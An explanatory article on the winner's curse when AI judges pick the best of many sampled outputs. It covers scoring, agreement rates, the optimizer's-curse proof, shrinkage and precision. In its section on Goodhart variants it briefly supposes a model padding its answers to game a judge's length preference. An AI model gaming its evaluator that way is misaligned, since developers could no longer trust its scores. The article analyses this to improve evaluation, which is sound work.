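# The winner's curse when AI judges select the best of many sampled outputs

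## AI judges, best-of-n selection and agreement with humans

A language model picks each small piece of its text partly by chance, so two runs on the same prompt usually give different answers, one often better than the other. Developers use this variation by running the model several times, scoring the answers with a second model (an AI judge), and keeping the answer with the highest score. But judges make mistakes, and a high score can come from a good answer or from an error in the answer's favour. The top-scoring answer therefore tends to be worse than its score suggests, which is called the winner's curse.

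### What a judge receives and returns

A judge is any model that scores or accepts another model's outputs. Some judges are general-purpose chat models that a developer instructs in ordinary English. Developers train others specifically to judge, either as reward models, which learn from human preferences to predict which answers people will like, or as learned verifiers, which predict whether a solution is correct.

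A judge receives the prompt, one or more outputs, and usually some instructions on what to look for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical examples of these instructions. In one, the judge rates a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and writes out its reasoning before giving the number. In another, the judge compares two responses to the same question and says which is better. Developers can also give the judge a correct answer to compare against, which helps on factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

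A score is the number a judge gives an output. Some developers ask the judge for this number directly, and others calculate it from smaller verdicts. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. The judge answered true or false for each criterion, and the score was the total weight of the criteria marked true, divided by the sum of all positive weights. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and last criteria, its score is 7/10. They also tried a judge that rated each criterion from 0 to 10, which separates answers that would tie under true-or-false verdicts.

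A cutoff, say 7 out of 10, turns a score into a verdict of accept or reject. Different uses call for different forms of judgment. According to *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges on the work of AI research agents, scoring a single output suits reward models and data filtering, choosing between two outputs suits preference training, and picking from a whole set suits best-of-n selection.

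The score stands in for true quality, meaning whether a piece of code works, an answer is correct or people would prefer the output. Nobody can observe true quality directly, so researchers measure it with human labels, unit tests (small programs that check whether code does its job) or known answers. The result of such a check is the output's reference label.

### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

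In best-of-n, the developer sends one prompt to the model n times and collects n outputs. The judge scores each of them. The output with the highest score goes forward and the developer discards the rest. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, writes the rule for a prompt x with candidates i = 1, …, n as

i* = arg max S(x, i),

where S(x, i) is the score of candidate i and a random draw settles any tie at the top. What the user gets out of it depends on the reference label of candidate i*, whatever its score.

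*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) traces the standard form of best-of-n selection to Cobbe and colleagues, who sampled many solutions to mathematics problems and ranked them with a learned verifier. The survey also cites Brown and colleagues, who found that in several fields with checkable answers, the share of problems that at least one sample solves grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. However, even when one of the samples is correct, the judge may pick a wrong one.

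Landesberg gives an example with four answers to one prompt, whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge would choose the first. If a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality is their average, about 0.74. Suppose instead that the model writes the answers in the order below, the judge gives them the (invented) scores in the third column, and the developer sets the acceptance cutoff at 0.75.

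| Answer | True quality | Judge's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.69 | 0.60 | reject |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.80 | accept |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.85 | accept |
| Fourth | 0.68 | 0.65 | reject |

Best-of-4 keeps the third answer. Its quality is 0.70, so on this prompt the developer would have done slightly better, on average, by picking an answer at random. The judge is still reasonably good. It scores the other three answers within 0.10 of their true quality, but it overrates the third enough to rank it above the second, which is the best of the four. A score of 0.86 for the second answer would have put it first.

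Rejection sampling uses the judge's verdicts and needs no ranking. In one version, the model writes answers one at a time until the judge accepts one. With the answers in the table, the judge would reject the first and accept the second, so the model would never write the third or fourth. In another version, the model writes the whole batch and the developer keeps every answer the judge accepts, here the second and third. Some papers also call best-of-n "rejection sampling", which can mislead readers, because when all the outputs are poor, best-of-n still returns one of them, while rejection sampling with a limit on the number of tries may return nothing.

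That happens often on hard prompts. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a study of models that reorder lists of items, the smaller of two models wrote eight responses to each of 6,000 prompts. A checking program kept the first response that was in a valid form and had the known correct item at the top of its list. Only 1,940 prompts, about 32%, had a response that passed. The program was given the correct answers, which a judge normally doesn't have.

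### Where developers select by judge

Landesberg reports that practitioners increasingly use reward models and LLM judges (language models used as judges) for best-of-n selection. The simplest use is to choose which answer a person will see. Zhang and colleagues had judges do this for their medical and scientific questions, and coding tools have brought it to ordinary customers. The code editor Cursor added such a feature in December 2025. According to Cursor's *Multi-Agent Judging*, several AI agents work on the same task in parallel, and once all have finished, a judge evaluates each solution, picks a winner and explains the choice. OpenAI also gave the name best-of-n to a feature of its coding agent Codex in June 2025, but there the user picks the best approach, according to the launch notice quoted in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*.

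Code patches (proposed changes to a program) suit selection because a model can write many but only one can be used. Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from software projects that a model has to resolve. Single attempts resolved 77.2% on average. The score rose to 82.0% when Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded the patches that broke the visible tests in the project's code, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This procedure combines rejection sampling, using the tests, with best-of-n selection by an AI judge.

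A judge can also choose among the work of different models. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), three models each wrote one patch for every problem on the same benchmark, and a fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked one of the three patches for each problem. Its picks resolved 78.2% of the problems, compared with an average of 76.1% for the three models and 84.4% for a perfect chooser.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) applies best-of-n selection at every step of an agent's work at a computer terminal, instead of only once the work is done. The model proposes N possible next actions. A selector model receives the full list and the task history, and returns the number of the action it judges most useful. The system then carries out that action and adds the result to the history. The selector compares the candidates directly without scoring them individually because, according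 to the paper, off-the-shelf models that score one output at a time tend to need several criteria and an average over more than one call.

The remaining large use of AI judges is filtering training data. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call rejection-sampling fine-tuning a standard method for training agents: the developer has a model attempt many tasks, discards the failed attempts, and trains the model further on the successes. For software tasks like those in SWE-bench, the project's tests can show which attempts succeeded. Where no such tests exist, a judge has to decide. In *CacheRL* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools, GPT-5 scored the answer quality of 1,527 example runs, and the 673 that scored at least 3 out of 5 were added to the 3,689 examples already in the training set. A judge's mistake here does more harm than a single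 bad answer, because the next model learns from it.

### How developers measure agreement

Careful developers compare an AI judge with people before they rely on it. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, lists the need to calibrate against human graders as a weakness of model-based grading. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators check automated scoring against human judgements "on a representative sample".

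In practice, a developer has the model answer a set of prompts and draws some of the outputs at random. People label these outputs, and the judge evaluates them without seeing the human labels. The agreement rate is the share of outputs for which the judge's verdict matches the human label.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, is a typical example of such a check. Six annotators each labelled whether 30 model responses broke a given rule, so two people saw each of the 90 cases. The judge matched the human label in 86.7% of 180 comparisons, while the people matched each other in 88.9% of 90. Some agreement is due to chance, because even two raters who label at random will sometimes agree. The benchmark therefore also reports Cohen's κ, defined as (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the agreement rate and e is the rate expected by chance. κ was 0.76 between people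 and 0.71 for the judge, which implies an expected chance agreement of roughly 54% for the judge.

An agreement rate is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes ties. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, compares judges that choose between two responses and may answer "tie". Two of its judges gave the same label in 66% of cases with ties included, and in 82% after the researchers excluded every case that either judge had called a tie. The study cites corresponding figures of about 63% and 81% for human raters, from earlier work by Zheng and colleagues.

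A single agreement rate also doesn't show which way the judge errs. If nine outputs in ten are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the reference label 90% of the time but is useless as a filter. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the share of satisfied criteria that the judge marks as satisfied and the share of unsatisfied criteria that it marks as unsatisfied. For selection, the second share deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a wrong output can be selected only if the judge accepts it.

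The reference labels have their own weaknesses. People disagree, and *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) takes the majority label as the human verdict when several people label the same case. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models instead of human labels, so their figures measure agreement with better judges, which may share the weaker judge's blind spots. *Time to REFLECT* avoids the problem by planting a known fault in a copy of an agent's work. Two people confirm that the fault is there, and the judge counts as correct if it prefers the original.

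A certificate supplements the measured rate with a guarantee, at a stated level of confidence, that the judge agrees with people at least, say, 90% of the time. The guarantee is calculated from a calibration set of examples with human labels. In the version Jung and colleagues propose, it covers new cases from the same source as the calibration set, and only when the judge is confident enough to give a verdict.

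Both the agreement rate and the certificate describe the judge's verdicts on cases drawn without regard to the judge's scores, whereas best-of-n selects the output that the judge scores highest. Suppose the reference label for the four answers in the table is "good" when true quality is at least 0.75. The judge's verdict is then right on the first, second and fourth answers, an agreement rate of 75%, but best-of-4 shows the user the third answer, the only one the judge got wrong. A single made-up prompt cannot show how often this happens. But developers who use best-of-n always check the judge on random outputs and then use it on outputs it has selected, so the agreement they measured may not hold for the outputs that users see.

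## The winner's curse and regressional Goodhart

Three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described the "winner's curse" in 1971 in auctions for offshore drilling rights. Each company bases its bid on its own experts' estimate of how much oil is there. The oil is worth roughly the same to whichever company pumps it, so the bids differ largely because the estimates do, and the company with the most optimistic experts tends to win and to overpay. The engineers wrote that, leaving aside the years before 1950, when land was cheaper, the Gulf of Mexico had paid off at "something less than the local credit union". They also saw that competition makes the curse worse, because a company that outbids fifty rivals has probably overestimated the oil more than any of them did.

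### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

The evidence from real auctions is suggestive but mixed. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reports that the winning bids at a 1969 sale of Alaskan leases totaled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen studied 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969 and found that 62% were dry and only 22% made a profit. A second analysis of the same sales, with different assumptions about prices and interest rates, concluded that the companies would have made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 regular bidders in that analysis would have earned more by cutting all their bids by a fixed proportion.

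Thaler distinguishes two forms of the curse. In the harsh form, the winner pays more than the tract is worth. In the mild form, the tract is worth less than the winner's experts estimated, but the winner may still make a profit. Only the mild form applies to AI judges, because nobody bids on the selected output.

The winner's curse can occur even when bidders underestimate value on average. Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' guesses averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. Similarly, a judge that is strict on average can overrate the outputs it selects. *On Competitive Bidding* restates the engineers' hypothesis that a company's estimates may be right on average over all the tracts it bids on and still be too high on average over the tracts it wins. A developer who has checked a judge on random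 outputs is in a very similar position.

The winner's curse can also occur without an auction. In an auction, many experts estimate the value of one object, while a manager comparing ten projects makes all the estimates alone. The arithmetic is nearly the same, because the highest of the ten estimates is likely to be an overestimate. Harrison and March (1984) used the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between how a choice turns out and what the decision maker expected. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) proved that someone who always picks the highest estimate will be disappointed on average. In best-of-n sampling, the judge is in the manager's position, choosing among n outputs instead of projects.

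### The theorem and its proof

Take n outputs with fixed true qualities q(1), …, q(n), and let S(i) be the judge's score for output i. The scores vary somewhat from one run of the judge to the next. Suppose they are unbiased, meaning that over many runs S(i) averages q(i) for every output. As before, i* is the output with the highest score. The theorem states that

E[S(i*) − q(i*)] ≥ 0,

where E stands for the average over runs. The overstatement of the selected output is, on average, zero or more.

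Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that compares the selected output with the truly best one. Call the best one b. Then

S(i*) − q(i*) ≥ S(i*) − q(b) ≥ S(b) − q(b).

The first inequality holds because b is at least as good as the selected output, so subtracting b's quality instead of the selected output's gives an equal or smaller result. The second holds because no output scores higher than the selected one. The right-hand side averages zero over runs because the judge is unbiased on every output, including b, so the left-hand side averages at least zero.

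The four answers in the earlier table make up one run. The judge selected the third answer, which had a score of 0.85 and a quality of 0.70, while the best answer had a score of 0.80 and a quality of 0.90. The three terms are therefore 0.15, −0.05 and −0.10. The judge underrated the best answer in this run. If it had overrated the best answer by 0.10, it would have overrated whichever answer it selected by at least 0.10.

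The proof makes no assumption about the distribution of the errors, which may depend on one another. The average overstatement is zero only if the best output always gets the top score. The proof also covers biased judges, for which the selected output's average overstatement is at least the judge's average error on the best output. If a strict judge marks the best output down by 0.2 on average, its selected outputs may be underrated on average, but by no more than 0.2.

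In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options have the same true value and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.85 on average, and this average disappointment grows with more options. It shrinks when the options' true values differ. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. With true values of −3, 0 and 3, the decision maker picks the best option 98% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07.

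The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) attributed the mistake to a simulation error in a correction, but Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the wrong number. The wrong figure matches the average of S(i*) − q(b), the middle term in the proof, which compares the top estimate with the value of the best option and so omits the loss in value from choosing a worse one. The corrected figure is more than twice as large, so a decision maker can choose well most of the time and still greatly overestimate the value of the chosen option.

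### The normal model

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Calculating the size requires an assumption about how quality and errors vary, usually that both follow a normal distribution. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses normal errors to describe what it calls regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the regressional case, this happens because people who select on an imperfect measure select "not only for the true goal, but also for the difference" between the measure and the goal. With an AI judge, the difference is the noise in its scores.

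Write the score as S = Q + Z. Q is the quality of an output, with mean m, and Z is noise with mean zero, independent of Q. Define the shrinkage factor

k = Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(Z)),

which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. The expected quality of an output with score s is then

E[Q | S = s] = m + k(s − m).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to study reward models. To derive it, let R = (Q − m) − k(S − m), the part of an output's quality that the formula misses. The covariance of R with the score S is Var(Q) − k(Var(Q) + Var(Z)), which is zero by the definition of k. Because R and S are jointly normal, zero covariance means they are independent. R therefore averages zero at every score, and rearranging gives the formula.

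Since k is less than 1 for any imperfect judge, the formula shrinks every score toward the mean. If half the variance in scores is noise, an output that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. The same formula applies to the selected output because the n outputs are independent draws. Once an output's own score is known, the other scores add no information about its quality, even when they are all lower.

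Suppose n = 16, the mean quality is 0, and quality and noise each have variance 1. The scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the same figure. The top score therefore averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50. The shrinkage factor is 1/2, so the selected output's true quality averages 1.25. With a perfect judge, it would average 1.77. The table repeats the calculation for judges with more and less noise.

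| Variance of the noise | Shrinkage factor k | Average top score | Its average true quality | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect judge) | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

The noisiest judge gives the highest top score but picks the worst output, so a developer who compared judges by the scores they gave their selected outputs would choose that judge.

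Still, even the noisiest judge in the table selects outputs that are clearly better on average than a random output, which has an average quality of 0. The judge with a noise variance of 1 achieves 71% of the improvement that a perfect judge would. In this model, that share always equals √k, which is also the correlation between score and quality. Because expected quality rises with the score, extra samples never make the selected output worse on average. The only harm is that the score overstates quality. With a noise variance of 1, a developer who takes the score at face value expects a quality of 2.50 and gets 1.25 on average.

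Gao and colleagues observed that true quality fell at high scores. This model rules that out, so they inferred that either the noise violated its assumptions or some other effect was at work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error distribution determines whether selecting too hard is useless or harmful.

Hu and Tang tested how well shrinkage predicts the winner's curse. They had Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite the instructions for a task, four rewrites at a time, and scored every rewrite by the model's accuracy on questions with known answers. They took a small sample of the questions, found the rewrite that did best on it, and measured its lead over the average rewrite on the remaining questions. With samples of 16 questions, the real lead was between 1% and 51% of the measured one, depending on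 the setting. The normal formula predicted this ratio with an average error of 0.064. They also estimated the shrinkage factor from a run's own scores and multiplied the winners' measured leads by it. The average lead was then within 0.6 percentage points of the true value, compared with 5.0 points off without shrinkage.

This is good evidence for the formula under conditions that suit it, since the noise came from which questions happened to be in the sample. An AI judge's errors rarely fit the formula's assumptions as well.

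### Extremal, causal and adversarial effects

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three other ways a measure can diverge from a goal, and answer length can illustrate how they differ from the regressional kind. Suppose a judge has learned, correctly, that longer answers to technical questions tend to be better. Among ordinary answers, the longest is usually better than average but often not the best, because some answers are long for no good reason. This is regressional Goodhart, which arises with any imperfect measure.

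Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches outputs unlike those on which the relationship was observed. If the judge's training examples were at most 500 words long and one of the sampled answers is 5,000, the judge may give it the top score because it extends "longer is better" to lengths where the rule is false. Gao and colleagues also give length as an example, and mention seeing optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. One can calculate the regressional shortfall in advance from the variances of quality and noise, but not the extremal one, because ordinary outputs contain no trace of it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the distinction to the one between interpolation and extrapolation.

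Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. For example, long answers may be better only because a model with more knowledge has more to write. A developer who notices this and tells the model to write at least 1,000 words will raise the judge's scores without adding to the model's knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant say that selection without intervention cannot produce this effect. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, to include cases where selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better. They expect such cases to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. The stricter usage seems better for best-of-n because it separates the effects of selecting outputs from those of changing how the model writes them.

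Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. For example, a model that had learned that the judge scores longer answers higher could pad its answers to get them chosen. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for such strategies, and warned that the trends they had measured might break down once models could use them. If nobody adapts the model to the judge and the model doesn't try to influence the judge, best-of-n can cause only the regressional and extremal effects.

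### The winner's curse and benchmark overfitting

Overfitting to a benchmark also produces scores that don't hold up later, but for a different reason. A system overfits when its developer or training process adjusts it to the particular questions in the test, for instance by letting it learn the answers. The winner's curse occurs even when sixteen finished systems take a test that none of them has seen. The best score will still tend to be too high, because the system that earned it was probably lucky with the questions.

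Testing the systems on new questions of the same difficulty can distinguish overfitting from the winner's curse. Systems that overfitted the old questions will do worse on the new ones, whether they ranked first or last. If the winner's curse is the only problem, the average score across all sixteen systems should stay about the same, while the winner's score drops and the scores of the lowest-ranked systems tend to rise.

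Overfitting and the winner's curse can occur together. In the first runs of Hu and Tang's experiments, the model that rewrote the instructions saw examples of failures from the same questions that Hu and Tang then used to rank its rewrites. Using more questions made the ranking more reliable but also gave the model more information, so they ran a second, pre-registered study. Best-of-n with a fixed model and judge is simpler because the model doesn't learn from the scores, so a disappointing selected output doesn't indicate that the model overfitted. The judge may well have overfitted its own training examples, which would add to the errors in its scores.

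### The Bayesian reply

Thaler points out that the winner's curse cannot occur if all bidders are rational. A rational bidder realises that winning would mean having the most optimistic experts, and lowers the bid to reflect what the tract is likely to be worth in that case. Smith and Winkler propose an equivalent adjustment for decisions. The decision maker starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before any estimates come in, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the estimates. This gives each option a posterior mean, its expected value given the estimates. The decision maker then ranks the options by their posterior means rather than by the raw estimates.

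In the normal model the posterior mean is m + k(s − m), so the top score of 2.50 becomes 1.25, which is what the output is worth on average. This correction removes the winner's curse for any selection method that uses only the scores, because the posterior mean already takes all of them into account.

This is consistent with the theorem that disappointment is unavoidable for unbiased scores unless the best output always wins, because "unbiased" has a different meaning there. The theorem assumes that outputs of quality q receive an average score of q. With posterior means, outputs with a score of s instead have an average quality of s. Only a perfect judge has both properties. For score S and quality Q, the first property implies that the average of S × Q equals the average of Q², and the second that it equals the average of S². The average of (S − Q)² = S² − 2SQ + Q² must then be zero, so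 the score always equals the quality.

The winner's curse therefore affects scores that have not yet been shrunk toward the average. A judge that keeps its scores near the average unless the evidence is strong may already have done some of this shrinking.

If the judge is equally noisy on all outputs, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-n picks the same output but with a less biased estimate of its quality. The order can change when the judge is more reliable on some outputs than on others. Suppose quality has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.25 on short answers and 4 on long ones. A short answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1.6, while a long answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 0.6, so a Bayesian would pick the short one.

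*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes!" Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the probability distributions would come from. For AI judges, a developer can estimate them from labelled outputs, but the estimate has to fit the group from which the judge selects. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores lay between prompts and 26% between answers to the same prompt. Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so a shrinkage factor estimated from all outputs together can be badly wrong for it.

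In the example with n = 16, suppose the average quality of the answers also varies from prompt to prompt, with variance 4. Across all outputs, quality now has variance 5 and noise still has variance 1. A developer who estimates the shrinkage factor from random outputs gets 5/6, and the shrunk scores pass every check on random outputs. For example, outputs with a shrunk score of 2 have an average quality of 2. But among the answers to any one prompt, the correct factor is still 1/2. The selected outputs have an average shrunk score of 2.08 and an average true quality of 1.25, so the Bayesian correction has removed only a third of the overstatement, and the checks on random outputs don't reveal the rest.

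### Errors that outputs share

The normal model also assumes that the judge's errors on different outputs are independent. Real errors often have a common cause, and the effect on selection depends on which outputs share that cause.

An error that affects all the answers to a prompt equally doesn't change which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler give an example with two options of equal value, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the decision maker will pick an overestimated option whenever there is one. If the two errors are always the same, the top estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average disappointment is zero. In Hu and Tang's formula, shared error is a separate term that adds only its own average to the expected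 overstatement. A judge that scores every answer too high on one prompt and too low on the next can therefore look unreliable and still choose well.

Errors that some answers share and others don't are worse. If a judge overrates all confident-sounding answers, the bias will make best-of-n more likely to select them, whatever their quality, and will make their scores overstate that quality more. Running the judge again won't remove this bias. In the example with equal variances, if the noise were fresh on every run, a second score for the selected output would average 1.25 and expose the problem, and averaging four scores per output before selection would cut the noise variance from 1 to 0.25. But if the error comes from a fixed preference of the judge, the second score will be about 2.50 again.

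A second judge may not help much either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies statistical models that predict how well people will do under different decisions, such as whether a refugee will find work in a given city. Researchers commonly use the same model to choose the best decisions and to estimate their benefit. A popular safeguard is to estimate the benefit with a second model trained on separate data. This removes the effect of random noise, because the second model's noise is unrelated to the choice, but it leaves any bias the two models share, for instance because both are too simple in the same way. In the paper's simulated refugee programme, no assignment to cities could beat a random one, yet the standard method still estimated gains in employment of around 60%.

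The simulation proves that accurate models can predict large gains that don't exist, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Predicting employment is also a different task from judging text. Still, two AI judges that learned from similar human preferences could easily overrate the same kind of answer, and the second would then confirm the first one's mistakes.

Rounded scores also depart from the model, because independent normal noise would almost never produce a tie. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to score answers from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different numbers, and two similar answers to the same prompt received identical scores about two-thirds of the time.

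## Agreement on random outputs and on selected outputs

The coarsest score a judge can give is accept or reject. Ties are then very common, so best-of-n amounts to a random choice among the accepted outputs. Counting is enough to show how such a judge can agree with the reference labels on 91% of random outputs but on only 71% of the outputs it selects.

### Counting the accepted outputs

Suppose a model answers hard questions and gets 20% of them right. The judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 random answers, the judge would accept 190 of the 200 right ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones.

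| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The judge's verdict matches the reference label on 190 + 720 = 910 answers, an agreement rate of 91%. But only 190 of the 270 accepted answers (70%) are right. Most of the agreement comes from the 720 wrong answers that the judge correctly rejects, which users never see.

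To write this as a formula, let a be the base accuracy (the share of random outputs that are right), t the true-positive rate (the share of right outputs that the judge accepts) and f the false-positive rate. Then

agreement rate = a·t + (1 − a)(1 − f),

share of accepted outputs that are right = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f).

Statisticians call the second quantity precision. It depends far more on the model's base accuracy than the agreement rate does. When the model is right 80% of the time, the same judge has an agreement rate of 94% and a precision of 97%. When the model is right only 2% of the time, the agreement rate is still 90%, but the precision is 16%. A developer who moved this judge to much harder questions and tracked only the agreement rate would see it fall by four points and miss the much larger drop in precision.

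*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends comparing judges by their accuracy on right outputs and their accuracy on wrong outputs, because neither rate changes with the mix of the two. That holds only if the wrong outputs stay equally easy to recognise. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers a judge accepts, also depends on which model wrote the answer. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and related models, but slightly fewer from unrelated ones.

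Lu and colleagues measure a judge's usefulness by its precision minus the model's base accuracy, which is 70% − 20% = 50 percentage points in the example. This is the expected improvement if the model keeps answering until the judge accepts. They tested the prediction on 144 pairs of models, and it matched the actual improvement more closely when they allowed up to ten attempts per problem than when they allowed up to three. The judge's overall accuracy predicted the improvement less well. Models that were better at solving problems were usually more accurate judges, but they didn't improve more by judging their own answers.

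All of these formulas treat prompts as equally difficult. But accepted answers to hard prompts are wrong more often, as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found for programming tasks.

Real judges can have high agreement with humans but low precision. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a judge decided whether texts written by medical language models gave a patient a particular sensitive diagnosis. A human annotator labelled 300 random texts without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge found the diagnosis in 51 texts and was wrong about 19 of them, but it missed none. The two therefore agreed about whether the diagnosis was present for 281 texts (94%), yet 37% of the judge's positive verdicts were wrong. In 15 of the 19 errors, the judge had inferred the diagnosis from symptoms alone. When the researchers reviewed the judge's other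 symptom-only verdicts by hand, they changed 890 of 1,084 labels on model outputs from positive to negative.

Low base accuracy is most harmful when a model attempts problems that few people can solve. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 run of a mathematics agent on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The agent's AI verifier passed answers to 212 of them. Human mathematicians could judge the correctness of 200 of these answers, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, a precision of 31.5%. Nobody knows the verifier's overall agreement rate, because the team didn't have time to grade everything. But if it was right to pass nothing on the other 488 problems, its verdicts were right in 551 of 688 cases, or 80%.

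The precision also depends on what counts as correct. Only 13 of the 63 technically correct answers addressed the problem Erdős had intended, and most of the others were correct only because the problem was stated in a flawed or ambiguous way. If only those 13 count as correct, the precision is 6.5%. The verifier still reduced the mathematicians' reading by more than two-thirds, but they could not have relied on its approval.

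### From one output to sixteen

Suppose the model in the worked example writes 16 answers to each question. The judge rejects a random answer with probability 0.73, so it rejects all 16 with probability 0.73^16, or about 0.65%. It therefore approves more than 99% of the selected answers. Each of these is a random accepted answer, so it has a 70% chance of being right. When the judge rejects all 16, the developer has to pick a rejected answer, which is almost always wrong, so the judge's verdict is almost always correct. The overall agreement rate on selected answers is about 71%.

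| Answers per question | Judge approves the selected answer | Selected answer is right | Judge's verdict on it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 20% | 91% |
| 2 | 47% | 34% | 85% |
| 4 | 72% | 51% | 78% |
| 8 | 92% | 65% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 70% | 71% |

Selection raises the user's chance of getting a right answer from 20% to 70%. Adding more samples never lowers accuracy, but it improves almost nothing beyond 16. However, the judge's approval rate is 29 percentage points above the true accuracy on selected answers, compared with 7 points on the random answers the developer checked.

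A judge's approval rate can even match the model's accuracy on random outputs and still overstate it on selected ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. These mistakes cancel out when the model's accuracy is 75%. The approval rate overstates accuracy below that point and understates it above. For the judge in the worked example, the break-even accuracy is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05), or 67%. At that accuracy, the judge approves 67% of random answers, and 67% of random answers are right. With best-of-16, it approves practically all the selected answers, but only 95% of them are right. The wrongly rejected answers no longer offset the wrongly accepted ones, because a rejected answer is selected only if all the others are rejected too.

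### How best-of-n weights the scores

Most judges give graded scores, and best-of-n then prefers some accepted outputs to others. To see which ones, rank outputs by the share of random outputs that score lower. This share is the output's quantile u, so an output at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of random outputs for the same prompt. It beats each of its n − 1 competitors with probability u, and all of them with probability u^(n−1). Any of the n outputs could be the one at that quantile, so the weight that best-of-n gives to quantile u is

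n·u^(n−1).

With one sample, the weight is 1 at every quantile. As n grows, the weight shifts toward the top quantiles. Adding up the weights above a quantile v gives 1 − v^n, the chance that at least one of the n outputs lies above v. The table uses this formula to show which quantiles the selected outputs come from.

| n | From the top half of scores | From the top 10% | From the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
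| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 94% | 34% | 4% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 81% | 15% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 47% |

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at n = 64, nearly half of the selected outputs come from the top 1% of scores. A developer who labels 200 random outputs will see about two from that group. If the judge is wrong about both, the measured agreement rate falls by one percentage point, which is too little to notice.

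Write A(u) for the judge's agreement rate on outputs at quantile u. The agreement rate on random outputs is the plain average of A(u) over all quantiles. On selected outputs it is the weighted average

∫ A(u)·n·u^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

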